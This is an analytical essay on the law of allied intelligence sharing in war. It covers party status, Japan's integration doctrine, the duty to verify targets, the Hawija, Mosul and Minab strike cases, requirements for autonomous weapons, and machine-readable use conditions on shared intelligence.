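By mid-2026 American intelligence was again helping Ukraine attack targets deep inside Russia. ForUA's *Американська розвідка допомагає Україні атакувати російські НПЗ* (2026), which relays a Financial Times report, says the intelligence helped Ukraine plan routes for long-range drones past Russian air defences to oil refineries. Ukraine had hit refineries at least 194 times since the start of the year. In August, Livingstone's *‘Everybody loves a winner’* (2026) reported that intelligence sharing was back to full strength.

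A refinery's location is publicly known, so the Americans could leave out the target's coordinates and still make an integral contribution to the attack through route planning.

In October the United States reportedly tried to restrict this use by warning Ukraine that it would immediately end all intelligence sharing if the refinery strikes continued, according to NV's *U.S. threatens to halt intelligence sharing if Ukraine continues striking Russian refineries* (2026), citing The Washington Post. Ukrainian officials then said that some key intelligence appeared to have stopped (Livingstone, *Ukrainian officials blame Pentagon for withholding life-saving intel from Kyiv*, 2026). Trump said that sharing was continuing.

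On 18 October Zelenskyy announced that the United States had resumed sharing intelligence, according to KSL's *US resumes intelligence-sharing with Ukraine after pause, Zelenskiy says*. According to h.ua's *Зеленський заявив, що США відновили обмін розвідданими з Україною* (2026), his office said the interruption lasted three days, and he said that only the United States gives Ukraine data on Russian ballistic missile launches. The threat concerned Ukraine's attacks, but Ukrainians said they had lost warning of Russian attacks.

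Militarnyi's *Deep Strikes in November* (2026) reports that Ukraine stepped up its campaign against Russian oil and gas, with attacks affecting about 60 per cent of Russia's refining capacity. As of early December 2026, no public account makes clear whether American intelligence still supports strikes on refineries. The last detailed reports establish only that missile warnings had resumed.

### Does "points of interest" change anything?

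The label made little legal difference. Under the test of directness and coordination, the relevant facts are that officers from both countries chose priorities together and that the Americans then supplied coordinates for Ukraine to fire at. Schmitt's test requires an intentional contribution, and everyone involved knew what the coordinates were for. The ICRC's approach is based on an official decision to support one side, which the United States had publicly announced. The rule for individuals depends on what an analyst sends and what it is for, and neutrality law depends on whom it helps.

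A different label would matter if it described a different practice. In 1999 American aircraft bombed a bridge at Varvarin, in Serbia, killing ten civilians. The German air force had put the bridge on a list of possible targets. As Marchant recounts, Germany's Constitutional Court described the listing as a "temporary and abstract assessment" and not a final decision to attack. The case concerned liability for the deaths, not party status, but the distinction between listing a target and deciding to attack it is useful here. The label "points of interest" fits a list of bridges that someone might attack one day, but not fresh coordinates for a rocket launcher that is about to fire.

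American officials also stressed that Ukraine combined American intelligence with its own and made its own decisions. Ukrainian commanders did retain the authority to approve engagements. The argument is weaker on whether the United States was a party to the conflict, because a contribution can be integral to an attack without being the only one.

By the scholars' tests, there is a strong case that the United States became a party to the conflict in 2022. The main argument against it is that governments didn't act as if it had. The United States maintained that it was helping Ukraine and not fighting Russia. In September 2024 President Putin said that Western-assisted strikes deep inside Russia with long-range missiles would put NATO countries at war with Russia, which implied that they weren't yet at war. But both sides had good reasons to avoid saying that two nuclear powers were fighting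 each other, so their statements are weak evidence of what they thought the law required. Wentker and colleagues don't classify any particular state, but they recommend that supporting states publish their own conclusions on party status, with reasons, where possible.

### Japan's rule against integration

Japan has tried for decades to answer this question in advance. Article 9 of its constitution renounces war, and its governments have read the article to allow force only in self-defence. They have also held that Japan's support for another state can become so closely tied to that state's use of force that Japan counts as using force itself, even if no Japanese soldier fires, a principle known as *ittaika*, or integration.

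In the late 1990s Ōmori Masasuke, who headed the bureau that advises the cabinet on legal questions, gave the Diet, Japan's parliament, four factors for judging integration:

- where the support takes place in relation to the fighting
- what the support consists of
- how close the relationship is with the forces that use force
- what those forces are doing at the time

The Japanese government held that Japan could pass intelligence to American forces as part of a general exchange of information, but that telling them to fire at a given point, on a stated bearing and at a stated angle, might be unconstitutional. So might flying a reconnaissance mission specifically to support another state's attack.

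A cabinet decision in 2014 and new security laws in 2015 loosened the doctrine. Support no longer counts as integrated if Japan provides it outside the area where combat is actually happening. The laws also let Japan use force if an attack on a close partner threatens Japan's survival. Integration largely stops mattering in that situation, because Japan may use force itself. It still matters in lesser crises, such as when American ships are fighting near Japan but the government hasn't found that Japan's survival is at stake.

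The doctrine covers only the data Japan gives, and at present some of the most important data comes to Japan from the United States. The Institute of Geoeconomics' *Why building an effective Japan-U.S. kill chain will enhance defense* describes how American satellites detect a North Korean missile launch and the US military relays the warning to Japan's forces, which alert the public and can try to intercept the missile. The article calls for a joint "kill chain" linking the two countries' sensors and weapons, and mentions a gateway between their command systems that they agreed to design together from 2020. If data flows both ways, a Japanese radar could support an American missile.

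Suppose a Japanese destroyer sends an American one a track of an enemy ship that is accurate and recent enough to fire on. The message gives the enemy ship's position, course and speed, and the American ship's computer works out the bearing and angle. The message contains no instruction, but it has the same effect as the forbidden instruction would.

Ōmori's factors suit the example better than the distinction between information and instructions does. The Japanese destroyer's data is precise enough to guide a weapon, the two ships share a network, and the American ship is about to fire. These factors suggest that the destroyer is part of the fighting. Only its location suggests otherwise, and the 2015 laws gave location more weight. The destroyer may be 200 kilometres from where the missile lands, outside the place of combat, while its radar guides the missile there.

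A network can also turn general surveillance into specific support, as it did between the two cruisers in the 1994 trials of Cooperative Engagement Capability. If a Japanese radar automatically updated a track more often to help an American missile, this would resemble flying a reconnaissance mission for another state's attack, except that no Japanese officer would have ordered it. Japan could keep its distinction between general surveillance and specific support by sending American ships only a delayed or less precise picture unless ministers approved more. People would then make the decision, but the network would lose much of the speed that makes it worth building.

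### Three feeds

Suppose B is at war with another state. With its government's approval, A can send B a daily summary of enemy movements, give coordinates when B asks for them, or stream a live track straight into B's weapon. The entries are judgements about how each test would probably apply, since no court has ruled on such a set of cases.

| Test | Daily summary | Coordinates on request | Live track into a weapon |
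|---|---|---|---|
| Directness and coordination | Probably not a party | Probably a party | Very probably a party |
| Schmitt's integral contribution | No, unless a particular attack depends on it | Yes, if B attacks with them | Yes |
| ICRC's support-based approach, by analogy | Unlikely to be a party | Probably a party | Probably a party |
| Direct participation by a civilian in A | No | Probably, for the analyst who answers | Perhaps nobody |
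| Strict neutrality | Probably a breach | Breach | Breach |
| Japan's doctrine, if A were Japan | General information | Close to an instruction to fire | Same effect as an instruction, without one |

The daily summary is the safest option for A, but how safe it is depends on what A puts in it. If A reports that three launchers are hidden in a named wood, B can send a drone there within the hour. A could reduce this risk by reporting on whole districts, or by waiting until mobile targets have probably moved.

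When A supplies coordinates on request, it knows that B wants to attack something and can refuse. For instance, B might ask where the launcher is, and A might decline to say because of the clinic. This arrangement gives A the most control over each strike, but it also leaves clear evidence that A took part, because each answer connects a person in A with a particular attack.

With a live track, the state's legal position can differ from that of its staff. A's data guides the weapon until it hits, so A's part in the attack is more direct than before. But no analyst in A chooses the target or sends the coordinates. The engineer who connected the feed six months ago had no specific attack in mind, and the technician on duty may not know that B has fired. The rule for individuals covers only someone whose act forms part of a specific attack, so it may cover no one in A. A as a state can still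 be a party, because its government chose to connect its sensor to a weapon and left it connected.

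## What must the state that fires check for itself?

Suppose B fires at the vehicle under the trees and it turns out to be a crane. B can't fully defend the strike by saying that A had called the vehicle a launcher. The law of armed conflict makes the people who plan or decide on an attack responsible for checking the target, and here they all work for B. They can use A's image when they check, but they can't leave the checking to A.

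Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires attackers to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is a military objective and that the Protocol doesn't forbid attacking it. This duty, which lawyers call target verification, is also customary law, so it binds the United States, which never ratified the Protocol.

"Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, so officers may consider the danger to their scouts and other demands on a small number of drones. The negotiating states rejected an earlier draft as unrealistic because it would have obliged attackers to "ensure" that they had identified the target correctly, as Sari explains in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). B therefore does not break Article 57 by hitting a crane by mistake if its officers did what they reasonably could to check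 the target, but it can break it by hitting a real launcher that nobody bothered to check.

Article 57 also requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target isn't military, that it has special protection, or that the harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. The drafters kept this duty separate because early observations can be partly wrong and the situation can change before anyone fires. If a drone operator sees the vehicle raise a crane arm while the battery is loading, the battery must stop the attack, even if the officer was careful ten minutes earlier.

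States disagree about how sure an attacker must be. The ICRC's commentary calls for more information even when doubt is slight, which critics consider impossible in war. Norway requires that the target is more likely than not to be lawful, and France and Spain want "reasonable certainty". Britain gives the target the benefit of the doubt only if the doubt is substantial. The United States asks for an honest belief that rests on more than speculation. If A's analyst puts the chance of a launcher at 70 per cent, that estimate meets Norway's standard but not the ICRC's, and lawyers could argue either way about the others.

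Sari thinks it is a mistake to look for one fixed threshold, because the certainty an attacker needs depends on the military advantage and the danger of getting it wrong. On that view, 70 per cent certainty might be enough for a vehicle that seems about to fire from open country, but not if the vehicle is 150 metres from a clinic.

### The four parts of verification

Sari divides verification into four parts. The attacker must gather information about the object and its surroundings, assess how reliable that information is, decide whether the object is legally a military objective, and confirm that the object it is about to hit is the one it has judged. Sari calls this last part individuation.

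The table applies these parts to the state that fires. Sari's paper is about how people and machines divide the work, so applying it to the division of work between allies extends its argument.

| Part | What A can supply | What stays with B |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | The image, with its time and position | Looking for what A did not collect, such as video of the clinic's entrance |
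| Assessing reliability | The age of the image, the kind of source and the analyst's doubts | Deciding whether all this is good enough for a strike |
| Characterising the target in law | A's opinion that the vehicle is a launcher and a lawful target | Reaching its own judgement under the rules that bind B |
| Tying the judgement to the object | A live track, if A still has a sensor on the vehicle | Confirming that the vehicle in its sights is the one in the image |

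A contributes most to gathering information. Its contribution on reliability depends on how much it is willing to disclose. A single satellite image contributes very little to the last part, because the vehicle may have left and another may have parked in its place.

The duty is to establish that the particular vehicle is a missile launcher and not a lorry. Knowing that missile launchers in general are military objectives isn't enough. An international tribunal took this approach to the 1991 shelling of the Old Town of Dubrovnik. The judges did not accept the bare claim that enemy forces might have been somewhere inside the walls. They looked for credible intelligence about the specific target and found none.

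The state that fires must also check targets on an approved list, because the targeting board may have approved them weeks before the strike. The Danish and Norwegian military manuals state that listing a target does not fulfil the duty to verify it, and that the attacker must keep reassessing the target until the attack. The British manual gives the example of an enemy headquarters that stops being a military objective when the unit moves elsewhere.

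### Relying on sources the attacker can't see

B may never learn how A got its information. Intelligence services hide their sources even from close partners, since a careless disclosure can get an agent killed or prompt the enemy to change its codes.

There is a good case for letting B rely on A anyway. Article 57 doesn't require attackers to collect the information themselves. When Britain ratified the Protocol, it declared that commanders have to base their decisions on information from all sources reasonably available to them. A's satellites may be much better than anything B owns, and A's agencies may already have tested the analysis. If B refused all intelligence with hidden sources, it might strike on worse information.

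The objection is that trusting A isn't the same as assessing A's report. A legal experts' manual on air and missile warfare says that sources should be up to date and reliable, and that attackers should allow for enemy deception. The Danish manual calls for several types of information, preferably independent of each other. B can't check that independence if A hides its sources, because three reports may all come from one informant.

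A partner's reliability can also change. Just Security's *The Netherlands Sets New Path for Investigating Evidence of Civilian Harm* reports that the United States has removed many of the teams that worked to reduce civilian harm, including some that kept American intelligence on civilians' locations up to date. The article argues that American allies should decide what information they must have before they join a strike, and that this is most urgent for states outside the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

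In the thesis *Know Your Enemy*, Marchant (2019) argues that humanitarian law does not define how good intelligence must be. In Marchant's view, better surveillance technology has raised expectations over two decades but has not produced a clear standard that every state can meet. Marchant also asks whether coalition partners should have to share intelligence so that the state that fires can comply with the law.

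A reasonable compromise would be for A to withhold a source's identity but share facts about its quality. A can usually tell B when someone last looked at the target, whether the information came from an image or an informant, how many independent sources there are and what the analysts doubted, all without exposing an agent. If A won't disclose even that much, B needs a recent observation of its own. Urgency also affects what B can feasibly check, which is much more for a bunker it has watched for a month than for a launcher that may fire in two minutes.

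### Hawija, 2015

On the night of 2 June 2015, Dutch F-16s bombed a workshop in Hawija, in northern Iraq, where the Islamic State group built vehicles for suicide attacks. The explosives inside blew up. US Army Central's *Informal AR 15-6 Investigation Findings and Recommendations* (2015) counts 111 buildings destroyed around the site and another 25 in a residential area about 500 feet to the north. Most accounts put the civilian death toll at about 70 or 80. *Committee Sorgdrager*, by PAX, a Dutch peace organisation that did research in the town, puts it at 85 or more.

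The fullest account of the Dutch side comes from the Commissie van onderzoek wapeninzet Hawija (2025), an official inquiry better known as the Sorgdrager commission. The coalition had been developing the target since December 2014 without the Netherlands. A working group considered the target on 28 May, the coalition's commander approved it the next day, and the F-16s struck four days later.

For a planned strike like this, Dutch pilots received a package that gave the exact aim points, the weapons, the importance of the target, any concerns about nearby civilians and an estimate of the harm. They had no way to assess the intelligence behind it. They often released their bombs from several kilometres away, too far to see whether anyone was near the target.

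The main Dutch safeguard was the "red card holder", an officer who could refuse a mission that broke the law of war or Dutch rules of engagement. Two pilots did this job at the coalition's air operations centre in Qatar, and both had arrived in May. They had no lawyer or intelligence specialist with them. The Netherlands had posted its legal adviser to Jordan because of Five Eyes restrictions at the centre, which the coalition had partly lifted for lawyers by February 2015. The Dutch decided in May to move the adviser to Qatar, but the adviser didn't start there until late June, after the strike.

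The Netherlands did use its red card. In the same month, it declined one mission after video showed civilians near the target. On another occasion, it refused to attack a chlorine plant because the estimate predicted civilian deaths. But the Dutch could act only on dangers they could see in the material they had.

The estimate of harm at Hawija left out the most serious danger. The target was a bomb factory, but according to US Army Central, the coalition's method did not account for secondary explosions because staff could not reliably predict them. The Dutch red card holders could accept a strike themselves if the estimate predicted no civilian deaths. Otherwise, they had to refuse it or consult their superiors. Leaving the explosives in the building out of the estimate could therefore mean that no one more senior considered the strike.

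The CIA, drawing on four human sources, agreed that the site probably belonged to Islamic State, but commented that the nearby houses created a risk of collateral damage. The American investigation doesn't record whether the Dutch received this comment. DutchNews.nl's *Dutch apologise to victims of Mosul bombing in 2016* reports that the Dutch inquiry found the Netherlands had been aware of the risks.

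The American investigator concluded that the strike was lawful because the evidence had not led anyone to expect civilian casualties. The investigator based this partly on 13 other attacks on bomb workshops, none of which caused comparable damage. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because some of those attacks came after Hawija and couldn't have informed the decision. Even 13 attacks without a disaster are statistically compatible with a risk of about one in five per attack.

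The Sorgdrager commission was more critical. It found that poor American intelligence and the Dutch inability to review it both played a major role, according to Just Security's summary of its report. DutchNews.nl's *Defence minister misinformed parliament on bombing of Hawija* (2025) reports that the commission also found that then defence minister Jeanine Hennis-Plasschaert gave parliament "incomplete and incorrect information" about the type of mission, how the weapons were used and the number of civilian casualties. Footage from the day after the strike later resurfaced, and the commission said it would modify its conclusions, according to another Just Security article. It published an addendum in January 2026. The footage bears on what the ministry knew after the strike, but not on what the Dutch could have checked before it.

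Ruben Brekelmans, a later defence minister, apologised in Iraq that month for "an error based on inaccurate intelligence", as quoted in Shafaq News' *Netherlands admits “error” in deadly 2015 Hawija airstrike* (2026). This is only part of the explanation, because the intelligence appears to have been right that the building was a bomb factory, so the Dutch did not attack the wrong object. But they lacked a sound estimate of how much explosive it held and who was living nearby. Verification under Article 57 and the separate duty to weigh civilian harm both depend on such information.

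It was probably feasible for the Netherlands to do more. Denmark, also outside the Five Eyes, sent an intelligence officer and a lawyer to Qatar along with its red card holder from the start. A Danish officer told the Sorgdrager commission that when Denmark refused missions, it was usually because the intelligence officer found the intelligence too poor. A Danish specialist might also have approved the Hawija strike, but would have been better placed to ask how much explosive was inside the target. The Netherlands has since committed to including legal and intelligence expertise in the approval of every strike.

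### Seven weeks in Mosul

In March 2016, Dutch aircraft bombed a building at the University of Mosul, killing seven civilians and leaving no survivors in the building. American intelligence had identified it as housing for Islamic State members and their families. By the time of the strike, the fighters appear to have left, and two civilian families were moving out because of earlier bombing.

The Dutch defence ministry found that seven weeks had passed since the last intelligence update. The Americans' estimate of civilian harm was equally old. Both were within the coalition's time limit, which remains classified. The ministry's investigation, *Onderzoeksrapport ‘Mosul’* (2026), recommends that planners of future missions consider the time between the last intelligence update and the strike.

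The Dutch case against relying blindly on a partner is stronger here than at Hawija, because a recent look at the building might have shown families carrying out their belongings. The partner was also slow to share doubts. The monitoring group Airwars told the US military in 2017 that the strike might have harmed civilians. US Central Command judged the report "non-credible" for lack of information, and the Netherlands did not hear about it until journalists published the story in 2023. Just Security reports that the command hasn't changed its assessment, although Dutch investigators have visited the site and spoken to survivors.

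### The school in Minab, 2026

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli campaign against Iran, a Tomahawk cruise missile hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab. The attack killed more than 160 civilians, most of them children. Just Security describes it as an alleged American strike.

Early indications are that the attackers used old maps on which the school was still part of a neighbouring military site. If so, the information was about ten years out of date. Satellite images from 2016 showed a wall between the school and the military site, and by 2018 they also showed playgrounds. Comparing the target file with a newer image would have been enough to recognise the change, without a secret source.

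This explanation is plausible but provisional. It doesn't identify the database, the agency that supplied the entry or the last person to review it. It also leaves open whether anyone looked at a recent image before the launch, and what they concluded. Without those facts, an outsider can't tell whether the attackers skipped a check or misread its result. But if the maps were the cause, it is hard to see why a check against current images would have been infeasible for a building whose location never changed.

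No public account suggests that the data came from an ally. If it was American, the attackers had access to their own sources and still didn't notice how old the information was. Better access to a partner's intelligence would help B only if someone also compared that intelligence with what is at the target now.

Many people have linked the strike to AI because of reports that the United States used targeting algorithms widely in the campaign. Just Security's *A Feasible Precaution Ignored* criticises such algorithms, but says it is not yet clear how far AI contributed to the failures at Minab. Software such as the Maven Smart System could have carried an old entry forward, or ranked it so highly that staff had little time to examine it. An officer working from a printed list could have made the same mistake. Software might even have caught the error, since it is suited to detecting new walls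 and playgrounds in satellite images.

The essay makes a similar guess about two attacks on cars that people had loaded with water containers, one by the United States in Kabul in 2021 and one by Israel in Lebanon in 2023. It suggests that software may have matched the loading to the pattern of a car bomb, but admits that outsiders can't know how the attackers selected these cars. The Pentagon's inspector general blamed the Kabul strike on confirmation bias, which can mislead people even when they don't use software.

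The essay proposes a test in which targeting software fails if it recommends a strike where a protected emblem, such as a red cross, is present. This test could help protect the clinic near the launcher. It probably wouldn't have helped at Minab, since schools don't normally display these emblems.

### What an autonomous weapon would need after launch

An autonomous weapon makes the four parts harder to combine because, when B launches it, nobody can yet confirm that the object it will hit is a launcher.

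The ICRC holds that people must make all the legal assessments before they activate the weapon, for every strike it might carry out in its area and operating time. Sari objects that people can't classify an object the weapon hasn't found yet. If only people may make these assessments, no such weapon could be lawful, which neither the ICRC nor most states claim. Sari concludes that the machine must do part of the verification, while the people who planned the attack stay responsible for it. Sari seems right that people can't assess each target in advance, though the ICRC's proposed limits on area, time and types of target would still reduce what can go wrong. On either view, the weapon needs at least three things after launch.

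The weapon must observe the object itself shortly before the strike and break off if its readings don't match the target description. The Israeli Harpy, which searches an area for enemy radars, does a simple version of this. According to its manufacturer, it compares the signals it detects with a library of known air defence radars, dives at a match and aborts if the radar goes silent. The signal is good evidence because it comes from the feature that makes the radar a target.

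A launcher under trees is a harder case. A weapon with a camera would have to recognise it by its shape, and a crane with its arm folded might look similar. The weapon could use A's image to choose where to search, but the image alone could not justify the strike.

The weapon would also have to look at the surroundings, because recognising a launcher says nothing about who is standing next to it. Sari describes three ways to handle the expected harm to civilians:

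- The weapon sends what it sees to a person who makes the judgement, which costs time.
- The weapon makes the judgement itself, which current AI can't do well enough in Sari's view.
- The weapon breaks off whenever it detects any risk to civilians or their property, which would rule out many lawful attacks.

Breaking off seems the best default near a town, even though the clinic might then protect the launcher from this particular weapon.

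Every piece of information that supports the attack needs an **expiry time**, after which the weapon may no longer rely on it. How long that is depends on how quickly things change. To use invented figures, if each building in a quiet town has a 2 per cent chance a week of changing its use, about 13 per cent of the target files on those buildings would be wrong after seven weeks. In a city under bombardment, with a weekly chance of 10 per cent, about 52 per cent would be wrong. If B accepted a 5 per cent risk that a file was wrong, files would expire after about 18 days in the town and a little over three days in the city.

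Information about the launcher would need several expiry times. The launcher's position may be useless after seconds, and a report that the street is empty may be useless after minutes, but the judgement that this type of vehicle is a military objective may last for the whole war. The weapon should abort the attack if any information it still depends on has expired, unless its own observation has replaced it. The clock has to start when A's satellite took the picture. If B's software restarts the clock when merging the sighting into a track, an hour-old image will look new.

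An expiry time limits how long intelligence may be used, but does not guarantee that the intelligence stays accurate until then. The intelligence for the Mosul strike had not expired under the coalition's rules. Even with unexpired intelligence, B would have to use any newer information it had.

The state that fires must check that it can receive cancellations and that someone can stop the weapon when new facts appear. In October 2014, two unidentified vehicles came into view after a Dutch pilot over Iraq had released a laser-guided bomb, so the pilot steered it onto waste ground. The pilot could not have done this with the GPS-guided bombs the Dutch also used, because they fly to preprogrammed coordinates.

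A radio link solves only part of the problem, since the enemy may jam it. Jamming will block a cancellation if the weapon continues without the link, and will stop the strike if the weapon aborts as soon as it loses the link. A compromise would let the weapon continue for a short time without contact, but only with a fresh observation and information that hasn't expired. The weapon would also have to check that a cancellation is genuine, or the enemy could send false ones.

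With allied intelligence, A's correction also has to reach the right weapon in time. If A's analyst recognises the crane two minutes before impact, B can call off the strike only if its system still links A's sighting to that weapon.

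## Do the conditions attached to intelligence travel with the data?

B also needs a link back to A's sighting to follow A's note that B must ask before using the sighting for a strike. The note is a use condition, a limit the provider of intelligence places on how the recipient may use it. Intelligence services have attached such conditions to their reports for decades, but they wrote most of them for human readers, who could remember a condition or look it up.

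### How providers limit use

Most sharing depends on originator control, the rule that the agency that produced intelligence decides how it is released or used further. British agencies call it the control principle. *International Partnerships* (2023), a report by the parliamentary Intelligence and Security Committee, which oversees the agencies, explains that an agency keeps ownership of what it shares. The recipient may not disclose the information, or even that it received it, without explicit permission. This protects sources and stops a report from returning through a third country and being mistaken for independent confirmation, the error that raised the estimated chance of a launcher from 50 to 94 per cent.

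American agencies mark some documents ORCON, for "originator controlled". *Application of Dissemination Controls*, guidance from ODNI, the office that coordinates US intelligence, requires recipients to get permission before passing such a document beyond a defined circle. They also need the originator's advance agreement to take "investigative, operational, or legal action" based on it. That second permission is very close to a use authorisation. The guidance governs American agencies, so A and B would have to agree on a similar rule themselves.

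The deadlines in the guidance are too long for the launcher case, where B may have minutes. An originator has three days to review a request to pass information on, and can generally extend that to seven. Urgent requests, such as those prompted by a military operation, must be answered within 24 hours. But an originator can also approve requests in advance, for named users or for a "type of use", and must state the approval in machine-readable form. A could therefore approve in advance strikes on launchers in open country, and still require B to ask first about anything near a town.

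A release marking covers only who may see a piece of information. American agencies, for instance, write "REL TO" followed by a list of countries. ODNI's *ICD 710* describes standard markings as the "primary means" by which American agencies protect their sources, methods and activities. A release marking can't show whether B's officer, who is allowed to see A's image, is also allowed to use it for a strike.

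In Britain, a recipient who wants to act on a report first asks the agency that produced it for permission, known as "action on". The agency can refuse, or agree to wording that hides the source. Partners also ask before passing reports on. Inspectors from IPCO, the office that oversees the agencies' use of surveillance powers, found evidence that GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, considered the risks carefully before agreeing to foreign services' requests to share its intelligence with others (*Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Annual Report 2019*).

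A provider can also ask for an assurance, a promise about how the partner will behave. The Intelligence and Security Committee calls the British process "necessary but imperfect". The officer who accepts an assurance must record why it is believable and whether the person giving it has enough authority to keep it. The agencies prefer a written assurance from a senior official but don't always get one, and some partners find the request demeaning. GCHQ says it stops sharing at once and investigates if a partner breaks an assurance.

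These promises rarely have the force of a treaty. Milanovic notes that treaties dealing specifically with intelligence sharing are "few and far between". Richards (2021) writes in *Intelligence Sharing in Remote Warfare* that even written memoranda are unusual, because MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, thinks insisting on them can imply distrust.

Britain's most detailed published rules on assurances, known as The Principles, are mainly about detention. They apply, for example, when Britain passes on intelligence so that a partner can detain someone, but there is a real risk that the partner will unlawfully kill the person instead. They don't cover a strike on a vehicle when nobody plans to detain the people in it.

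Finally, a provider can leave details out of the intelligence it shares. American originators who use the ORCON marking must separate information about the source from the substance of the report, often with a "tearline" below which the text is safe to share more widely. A provider can also withhold a precise location, as Germany did with phone data.

### Four conditions and who could check them

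In November 2002, MI5, Britain's domestic security service, sent American agencies telegrams about a group of men flying from London to Gambia. The Intelligence and Security Committee's *Rendition* (2007) found that MI5 had prohibited any action based on its intelligence. Gambian agents arrested the men anyway, and the Americans later took two of them, Bisher al-Rawi and Jamil el-Banna, to Guantánamo Bay. The committee accepted that MI5 could not have foreseen this, because the United States had honoured such caveats for 20 years.

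The Rendition Project, a research group, notes that earlier telegrams had limited the intelligence to "research and analysis purposes only", but the telegram with the flight number, the delayed take-off time and the names the men were travelling under carried no such limit. That telegram was the most useful one for an arrest. MI5 may have assumed that the earlier wording still applied, but a condition written into individual messages covers only the messages that include it.

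In the same case, one of the telegrams mentioned a home-made electronic device in the men's luggage that might have been part of a car bomb. The Intelligence and Security Committee saw no evidence that MI5 ever corrected this by sending the final assessment of the device. A tribunal at Guantánamo later cited what appears to be the same device against el-Banna, and wrongly said it was found in Gambia, although police had found it at Gatwick airport.

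Britain could see that the Americans had broken the condition because the arrests were hard to hide. It protested, and the United States ignored the protests. Most intelligence sharing doesn't lead to an arrest that would reveal a breach. Statewatch's *Damning report from the parliamentary intelligence and security committee on rendition* points out that GCHQ passed intelligence to its American counterpart, the NSA, which could have passed it to the CIA. An agreement required "explicit permission" for that, and the committee simply had to accept that the agreement worked.

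German services gave American agencies the mobile phone numbers of suspected extremists, with notices restricting their use. According to evidence to a parliamentary inquiry that ended in 2017, the notices were meant to rule out use for targeted killing. One version reportedly allowed force against a present or imminent attack. The Americans could receive that wording unchanged and still interpret it differently, since American lawyers have read "imminent" to include threats with no known date.

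The German government also argued that a phone number was too imprecise to guide a strike. But a computer scientist who advised the inquiry concluded that a drone with the right equipment could use the number to locate the phone. This is another example of cueing, because the recipient could measure the location that Germany had withheld. Germany could check whether that had happened only by asking the Americans.

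In May 2020, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court set stricter requirements for the BND, the foreign intelligence service. Before sharing surveillance data abroad, the BND must satisfy itself that the recipient will respect basic legal standards and, for example, will not use the data to kill people in breach of human rights or humanitarian law. It can rely on a general assessment of the recipient country only if nothing about the particular case casts doubt on that assessment. The court also held that the BND's promises of secrecy to foreign partners must not keep independent German overseers from doing their work. These overseers can now examine why Germany shared a phone number, but they can't inspect the American system that received it.

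The United States has also faced this problem as the supplier of intelligence to Israel. Richards cites an account that it slowed intelligence sharing after Israel used American information to bomb an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981. In June 2024, during the war in Gaza, the Washington Post reported that Israel could use American intelligence to find hostages and Hamas's top leaders, but not to target ordinary fighters. Reuters later reported that American officials cut off a live video feed from a US drone over Gaza for at least a few days in the second half of 2024, partly because they doubted Israel's assurances that it would follow the law of war.

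American officials knew what their drone was filming, but not everything Israeli officers did with the video. They could switch off the whole feed but could not block a particular use of it. Israel had reportedly been using the video to look for both hostages and Hamas fighters, so a cut that hindered strikes also hindered the search for hostages.

Britain applied its condition before sharing the information. From December 2023 it flew unarmed surveillance aircraft over Gaza. The government said the flights were solely to locate hostages and that it would pass on only information relevant to rescuing them. Britain's condition is the easiest of the four to check, because British overseers could in principle compare what the aircraft recorded with what Britain sent. It also doesn't depend on Israeli good faith for any footage that Britain withheld.

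But information that locates a hostage also locates the captors. In June 2024 Israeli forces freed four hostages from Nuseirat in an operation that, according to Gaza's health ministry, killed more than 270 Palestinians. There is no public evidence that British information contributed, but the operation illustrates that "for hostage rescue only" and "not for strikes" are different conditions, because a rescue can include air strikes.

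In all four cases, the provider could keep good records of what it sent but few of what happened next. Since 2019, GCHQ has recorded each permission to share bulk data on a standard form that covers the partner's safeguards, and IPCO inspects these arrangements. Agencies can keep fewer records of ordinary sharing. In its report for 2017, IPCO accepted that they need not log every instance when the partner has an exemplary human rights record, especially if they share with it regularly. This saves a lot of paperwork, but agencies may then have the fewest records of sharing with the partners who receive the most intelligence.

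Without a log of every use of its data, A can't tell whether B keeps its promise. A could ask B for one, but B might refuse because the log would reveal its operations. A might not want the log either, because if it showed unlawful strikes, it could give A's officials the knowledge that makes a state complicit.

### A label that software can read

NATO has two standards for attaching limits to data in a form that software can process. STANAG 4774 defines the format of a confidentiality label. STANAG 4778 defines how to bind the label to the data, whether inside the file, in a wrapper around both, or in a separate record that refers to the file. The sender can also add a digital signature covering the data and the label, so the receiver can detect changes to either.

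The signature doesn't make anyone obey the label, and it covers only the file that A signed. If B's software copies the coordinates into a new message, that message has no label until B's software creates one.

A receiving system can use the label for attribute-based access control, in which software compares attributes of the user, such as nationality, clearance and post, with attributes of the data. The rules can also depend on the action the user wants to perform. The table gives a simplified label for A's image. The last row was added for this example.

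| Field | Value | Effect on access |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | State A's security policy | Determines how software interprets the other values |
| Classification | Secret | Blocks users without the clearance |
| Releasable to | State B | Blocks users from other states |
| Originator and time | A's imagery agency, 09.40 | None |
| Free-text mark | "For warning. Ask A before any strike." | None |
| Permitted use (added) | Warning | Blocks other uses, if B's system supports the field |

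None of the usual fields can express "for warning, not for targeting". "Releasable to" comes closest, but it would give B's targeting officer the same access as B's air raid warning staff. A can write the condition in the free-text mark, which a person may read but access software will not act on.

The format lets a state or an alliance define new categories. A category can be restrictive (the user needs every listed value), permissive (one matching value is enough) or informative (it has no effect on access). "Permitted use" would work as a permissive category with the value "warning". The standard can carry the condition only if A and B first agree on the new category and build it into their systems.

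They would first have to define what "warning" covers. It presumably lets B move its troops away from the launcher. It is less clear whether B may send a drone to look, knowing the drone could return with coordinates for a strike. If A wants to prevent cueing, the definition has to exclude this use explicitly.

B's system would also have to identify the purpose of each request. It could ask users to choose one from a menu, but an officer in a hurry can choose "warning" and then pass the coordinates to the artillery. Assigning a purpose to each program is safer. The program that alerts B's troops could read A's sighting, but the one that nominates targets could not. A third program, which checks nominations against known civilians and friendly forces, could read the sighting to stop a strike. The air defence accidents also suggested that data that can't be used to start a strike should still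 be available to stop one.

The system must also deal safely with a label it doesn't recognise. When data crosses from one country's network to another, software often translates the label, so that A's "secret" becomes B's equivalent, but B may have no equivalent of "permitted use: warning". If the software drops the unknown field, the condition disappears before anyone in B has opened the image. If it blocks the whole file, B gets no warning about the launcher. A reasonable default would be to show the file to a person and keep it out of every automatic process until someone resolves the label.

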